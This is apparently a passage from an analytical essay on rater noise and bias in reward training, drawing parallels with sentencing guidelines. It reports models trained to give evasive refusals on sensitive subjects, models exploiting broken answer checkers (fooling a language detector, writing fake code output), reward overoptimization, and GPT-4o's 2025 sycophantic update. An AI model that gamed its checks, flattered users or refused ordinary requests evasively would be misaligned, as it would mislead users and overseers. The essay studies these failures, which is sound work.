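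A time-series study compares what happened after a guideline with the trend before it. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues did this in 2019, using a severity scale they had built from magistrates' comparisons. They found no conclusive evidence that the guidelines had caused the general increase in sentence severity, although three early guidelines did increase the use of custody.

This result does not rule out a slow effect. Suppose each new guideline's starting points are based on recent sentences, and courts go above a starting point more often than below it. Sentences would then rise gradually with each revision, without any sudden change when a guideline took effect. In a time-series study, this rise could easily look like part of the existing trend.

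Even proof that the guidelines made sentences harsher would not settle whether they introduced bias, because the earlier sentences may have been too lenient and a sentencing council may raise a starting point deliberately.

A developer can randomly assign raters to the old guideline or the new one, which gives a clearer answer than English researchers could get. Both groups judge the same replies in the same weeks, so changes in the model or its users cannot explain a difference between the groups' judgments. Keeping a small group on the old guideline for several months would also reveal any gradual drift.

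### Evasive answers and confident guesses

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an instruction that had produced a shared error among evaluators. In earlier work, they had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless of two replies to a provocative request. A reply such as "I can't answer that" can hardly do harm, so the crowdworkers often chose it. Models trained on these choices became evasive about sensitive subjects.

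The crowdworkers had followed the instruction correctly, and more careful workers would have preferred the evasive replies even more consistently. For a later round of comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers that if both replies were harmless, they should choose the one that explained the problem over the one that avoided it. This change corrected the instruction itself, which extra raters or a better calibration session could not have done.

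Developers were still working on this problem in 2025, when OpenAI described a training method called safe completions. The method judges whether the model's answer is safe instead of first sorting the user's request into "comply" or "refuse." Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical may be a student, a worker or a poisoner. A useful answer can explain the hazards without giving the details needed to hurt anyone, but a rater who can only approve or reject the request cannot reward that answer.

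A scoring rule can also encourage the opposite fault. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage models to guess, because a wrong answer scores zero and so does "I don't know." OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score if wrong answers cost 0 | Score if wrong answers cost 1 |
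|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher under the usual rule, though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Graders who have an answer key will seldom disagree about which answers are right, so their kappa could be close to 1 even though the scoring rule rewards guessing. How much to penalize a wrong answer depends on the use. A guess may be welcome in a pub quiz, but a wrong drug dose is much worse than no answer.

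Raters can also share a bias that nobody wrote into an instruction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later said this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Averaging millions of ratings cancels out random clicks, but if people tend to like being praised, the average will still reward praise. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with users, and the company released it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

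### Tests for introduced bias

Suppose a developer writes a new guideline for replies to people in debt, under which raters must fail any reply that gives specific financial advice without recommending a professional. Raters are randomly assigned to use either the old guideline or the new one, and both groups judge the same 400 replies. Kappa rises from 0.45 under the old guideline to 0.75 under the new one, and the share of failed replies rises from 20% to 32%.

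**Comparing the averages as well as the spread shows whether raters have become stricter or more lenient.** In this example, 60 replies that used to pass now fail, and only 12 have moved the other way. The new guideline has made raters stricter, but that alone does not make it biased, because reducing noise can also change an average. If 10% of replies should fail and careless raters get a random tenth of all verdicts wrong, they will fail 18% of replies (9% correctly and 9% by mistake), while careful raters would fail only 10%.

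The guideline's owner should therefore judge the 72 replies whose verdicts changed, with other replies mixed in and both verdicts hidden. If the owner fails most of the 60 that went from pass to fail, the old raters were too lenient, but if the owner passes most of them, the guideline has introduced a bias. A developer using a model judge should make the same comparison whenever the prompt or the model changes, because Lyu and Thompson found judges that ranked answers about equally well but whose average scores differed by more than 4 points.

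**Compare subgroups from the start of the process.** Suppose a classifier marks some users as financially vulnerable, and raters apply a stricter rubric to the replies those users receive. The classifier marks people who write in a second language twice as often as other users in the same situation:

| | First-language writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as vulnerable | 10% | 20% |
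| Replies that pass, if marked | 40% | 40% |
| Replies that pass, if not marked | 90% | 90% |
| Replies that pass overall | 85% | 80% |

The raters treat the two groups identically under each rubric, so comparing replies rated under the same rubric would show no difference between the groups. The developer would find the difference only by comparing all the replies, regardless of rubric. Starr and Rehavi similarly began their comparison with arrests instead of recommended sentences.

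With 500 replies in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 5 points. A more sensitive test is to write the same request in both styles and send both versions through the whole process. The developer should also compare the rubrics themselves, because everyone marked as vulnerable may be receiving vague replies, just as everyone convicted of selling crack received a harsher sentence than someone who sold the same amount of powder cocaine.

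**Outside experts can help check for bias.** The developer could have experienced debt counselors judge 200 of the replies, three counselors to each, without seeing the guideline or the raters' verdicts. The counselors would say whether they would want a client to receive the reply. Suppose the majority of counselors disagrees with the raters on 40 replies. If the counselors would pass about 20 of these and fail the rest, there is no sign of an overall bias. If they would pass 36, the guideline is probably leading raters to reject good advice. This test could also have revealed a problem with the interview checklist on which family doctors scored below students.

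The counselors may still be wrong. They might underrate a legal risk that the guideline was written to avoid, and their written reasons should show whether they did. Outsiders can also share the raters' bias, so it helps to choose people whose habits and incentives differ from the raters'. For example, asking more ChatGPT users for a thumbs-up would not have exposed the flattery problem.

**Later outcomes can serve as a check where they exist.** A month after the conversation, the developer could ask users who agreed to take part whether they had contacted their lender, missed a payment or paid a fee they could have avoided. An immediate satisfaction rating is a weaker test because a reassuring reply can feel helpful at the time even if it doesn't help with the next bill. For other tasks, the outcome might be whether a program still works or a forecast came true.

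Outcomes are usually easier to observe for one verdict than for the other. Few patients with a clear scan get a biopsy, and similarly, users never see most of the replies that a guideline teaches the model to avoid. The developer can show volunteers a small random share of the failed replies, after a counselor has confirmed that those replies are safe, and track the outcomes. The results should be reported for all replies combined as well as for each grade, because moving borderline cases from one grade to another can make the outcomes in both grades look better, as it did with Gleason scores.

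## Weighing noise against bias when judgments train a model

A reform that makes raters more consistent but moves their average further from the right answer can improve a court's decisions and still harm a feedback pipeline. A defendant gets one sentence and a patient usually gets one diagnosis, so one person bears the full error of each judgment. A reward model is trained on thousands of judgments, so independent errors partly cancel, but errors that the raters share remain. The AI model trained with that reward model then learns to produce whatever the shared errors reward.

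Suppose a new guideline cuts the noise in raters' scores from 10 points to 5 on a 100-point scale but raises their bias from 3 points to 8. The table shows the mean squared error, bias² + noise².

| | Old guideline | New guideline |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 9 + 100 = 109 | 64 + 25 = 89 |
| Average of 2 independent judgments | 9 + 50 = 59 | 64 + 12.5 = 76.5 |
| Average of 25 independent judgments | 9 + 4 = 13 | 64 + 1 = 65 |

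The new guideline is better only for a single judgment. It is already the worse choice when two judgments are pooled, and with 25 it makes the error five times as large. Pooling helps less when raters' errors overlap, but the errors of 25 raters would need a correlation above 0.72 for the new guideline to be better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models.

A reward model usually trains on one verdict per pair of answers, rarely on 25 judgments of the same answer, and learns what the winning answers have in common. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but random error has a 20% chance of flipping each verdict. The recorded share for A falls to 74%, and the gap between the two rewards falls from 2.2 to 1.0. A still gets the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below half.

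Suppose the raters share a bias toward flattery that adds 0.5 to a flattering answer's score, in the reward model's units. A candid answer that should beat a flattering one by 0.3 will then lose by 0.2, and raters will choose the flattering answer 55% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of that 55% more precise but would not remove the bias.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

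This argument is easiest to test on tasks with checkable answers, because researchers know which rewards are wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately broke the program that checked the answers. The percentages below come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. With an accurate checker, the model reached 85.6%.

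| Error in the checker | What the model learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong verdicts at random | Correct arithmetic | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to fool the language detector | Slower learning |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly" and mostly reason correctly | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Falls to 0.6% |

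Random errors were not always harmless, since one model finished lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. But the worst results came from errors that a model could learn to trigger.

Egashira and colleagues also compared two checkers that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough. One accepted answers that were too high or too low, and the other accepted only those that erred in one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse results, apparently because the model learned to err in that direction.

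Other studies in the review found that models can learn despite a great deal of random error. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed. Qwen models may be unusually resistant to wrong rewards. A related Qwen model improved by 21 points on the same test with random rewards, perhaps because the test questions were already in its training data. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

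*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance in programming tasks, but its controlled tests flipped results at random and did not model persistent blind spots. The study also used real AI models as checkers. Gupta and Joshi report a best reward of 0.70 with a small checker and 0.87 with a larger one. The small checker may simply have made more mistakes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the pattern of mistakes.

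There is less evidence from preference training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model as the rater to produce up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on them. In one version they added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. Quality still rose with the number of comparisons, following the same kind of curve. The curve explained about 95% of the variation with the noise and 97–99% without it. These figures measure how well the curve fits the results, so they don't show how much the noise reduced quality.

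Some shared errors are harmless too. Raters may all write "much better" when they mean "slightly better." In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that learn the thresholds between such labels from the data. A shared habit of exaggeration should then shift the thresholds without changing which answers rank highest.

### Optimizing against a flawed reward

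A reward model can have exploitable errors even if its raters made none. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed this by using a large reward model in place of human raters to label training data for smaller ones. As they optimized answers against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

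Noise never cancels completely in a finite set of labels, and what remains becomes a fixed error in the reward model once training ends. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of 100 replies will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that gain is real, because choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score.

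More data reduces this leftover error, but slowly. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises it by only about 40%. The number of comparisons also limits how hard a developer should optimize. Ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from at most about ten times as many candidate replies.

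A shared bias does not shrink as the data grows, and optimization can make its effect much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the simplest case, where all flattering replies get one reward and all candid replies another, their result reduces to:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × gap)

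The gap is the extra reward for flattery, and β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. In the earlier example, the gap was 0.2 and raters preferred the flattering answer only 55% of the time. If a model starts out flattering in 10% of its replies, training with that gap raises the share to 45% when β is 10 and to 86% when β is 20.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies got a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring reply made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The test does not show whether the reward models' errors came from human raters, because some of the models may have been unable to identify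 the right answer.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI strengthened a biased signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

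The new reward used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worst in this arrangement, because a user with a mistaken belief may reward an answer that repeats it.

In the user trial before the release, OpenAI looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings and choices between answers. A model trained partly to win users' approval was likely to do well in such a trial. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

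OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so a bias that was small in any one rating could affect a very large number of conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results that separated the effects of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up reward.

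### When noise costs money or becomes bias

Developers still have good reasons to reduce noise. If random slips flip a fraction q of close comparisons, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons to measure a preference as well as it could without them. The multiple is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, a common set of human comparisons, are wrong. The estimate assumes that each comparison has a right answer. If it were correct and the errors were random, the set would measure preferences about as well as a clean set a twentieth its size.

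The errors are probably not random, though, since raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Noise that varies with the content can distort a reward model even if no rater favors one kind of answer. Suppose raters spot the better of two short answers 90% of the time, but skim long answers and spot the better one only 60% of the time. The reward model will learn a reward gap of 2.2 between good and bad short answers, but only 0.4 between good and bad long ones. Training a model on those rewards penalizes mistakes much less in long answers than in short ones.

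Methods designed for random errors can fail on errors like these. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated control tasks, with label errors that depended on features of the behavior. A leading method for handling noise did much worse in some settings, and a method with no noise correction outperformed it in most. They also found that language models' errors resembled these content-dependent errors, so training on model judgments may run into the same problem.

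The harm from bias depends on how the features are distributed. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), errors tied to an irrelevant feature acted much like random errors when the features followed a bell curve, but not when the features were skewed. No method could undo errors on close calls. A small set of carefully checked labels can help with other errors, and *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using one to correct a reward model trained on noisy data. The rule's owner would be a natural source of those labels.

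Pattern noise becomes bias when a few people supply most of the labels. Suppose raters' tastes for blunt answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 100 raters contribute equally. Their tastes mostly cancel, and the pool typically leans by 1 point. If five of the 100 supply 80% of the labels, the pool typically leans by 3.6 points, about the same as with eight raters contributing equally. Asking those five for more labels would average out their occasional slips but not their tastes. A pipeline with one model judge is the extreme case, because a single rater supplies every label.

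Even occasion noise can fail to cancel out if something affects many raters at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that training can absorb and amplify bias from raters' state while they work. For example, if most raters label at the end of a long shift, fatigue could push many of their verdicts the same way. It would help to spread each type of prompt across raters and times of day, and to limit the share of labels any one person supplies.

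### One judgment each or ten

A developer with money for 50,000 judgments can have raters judge 50,000 pairs once or 5,000 pairs ten times. Suppose the aim is to learn how much people value some feature of an answer, such as advice to see a doctor. Its value varies from one prompt to another, and each judgment adds noise. With n pairs and k judgments of each:

variance of the estimate = (variation between prompts + noise² / k) / n

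Suppose 50,000 judgments are available, and the variance between prompts and the squared noise are both 100. If 50,000 prompts are judged once each, the variance of the average is (100 + 100)/50,000, or 0.004. If 5,000 prompts are judged ten times each, it is (100 + 10)/5,000, or 0.022, which is more than five times as large. Repeating a judgment reduces only the noise, while a new prompt also shows how people's preferences vary.

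This assumes new prompts are free. If an expert-written medical prompt costs nine times as much as a judgment, the best number of judgments per prompt in this example is three, the square root of nine.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared the two ways of spending 50,000 labels. They trained model judges to predict what share of raters would prefer answer B. For the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, they used supervised training, in which the judge learned to reproduce the average label. For the 50,000 pairs with one label each, they used reinforcement learning with this reward:

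reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted share, and y is 1 if the label favored B and 0 if it favored A. If 70% of raters prefer B, the average reward is highest when the judge predicts 0.7. The judge can therefore learn the share from single labels, although nobody has measured it for any one pair. The researchers also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

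| Labels and training | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs, ten labels each, supervised | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Same, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 50,000 pairs, one label each, squared reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| 50,000 pairs, one label each, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

The errors are mean squared differences from the share among ten labels on 1,000 new pairs. Single labels with the squared reward gave the best results for both models, which Li and colleagues credit to the greater variety of prompts. But the training method changed along with the labels, and the method clearly affects the results. With the logarithmic reward, the single-label Qwen judge did worse than both of its ten-label counterparts, which contradicts the paper's claim that single labels were consistently better. A cleaner experiment would train judges the same way on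 both sets.

The labels also came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that played randomly chosen personas. On a separate test with human labels, the best single-label and ten-label judges differed by only about 1 percentage point in how often they agreed with the majority.

Collecting one judgment is still the better choice for most training pairs according to the arithmetic, and the experiment is consistent with this. But developers should collect repeat judgments on a small random sample of pairs to find out why raters disagree.

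### Training data, benchmark scores and release decisions

Noise and bias matter differently when a developer uses the same raters to compare finished models. Suppose two models each answer 500 prompts, and individual scores have independent noise of 10 points. The noise in the difference between the two averages is then 10 × √(2/500), or about 0.6 points. A rater that scores every answer 8 points too low doesn't change the difference, but one that adds 3 points to long answers can rank the wrong model first if that model writes longer answers. If the developer instead requires an average score of 80, the first rater's error lowers each model's average by the full 8 points.

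Noise matters more in a small benchmark. If a safety test has only 20 dangerous requests, one mistaken verdict changes the failure rate by 5 percentage points. It is therefore worth having several people judge each reply, though this would be wasteful for most training data.

A decision to release a model is a single judgment, like a criminal sentence, so errors in other decisions can't cancel its error. With one reviewer, the new guideline in the opening example is an improvement because it lowers the mean squared error from 109 to 89. But keeping the old guideline and averaging the scores of two independent reviewers would lower it to 59. Even for a single decision, a second reviewer is worth trying before accepting more bias.

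OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025. Its user trial had little noise but shared a bias with the training reward, while its expert testers had only a vague complaint. OpenAI relied on the trial and later called this "the wrong call." It has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior even when trial results look good.

A company in that position can make the testers' doubts easier to weigh. It could show 20 testers the same conversations with the old and new models, without saying which is which, and have each separately choose the more flattering model. If the two models were equally flattering, 15 or more testers would pick the new one only about 2% of the time.
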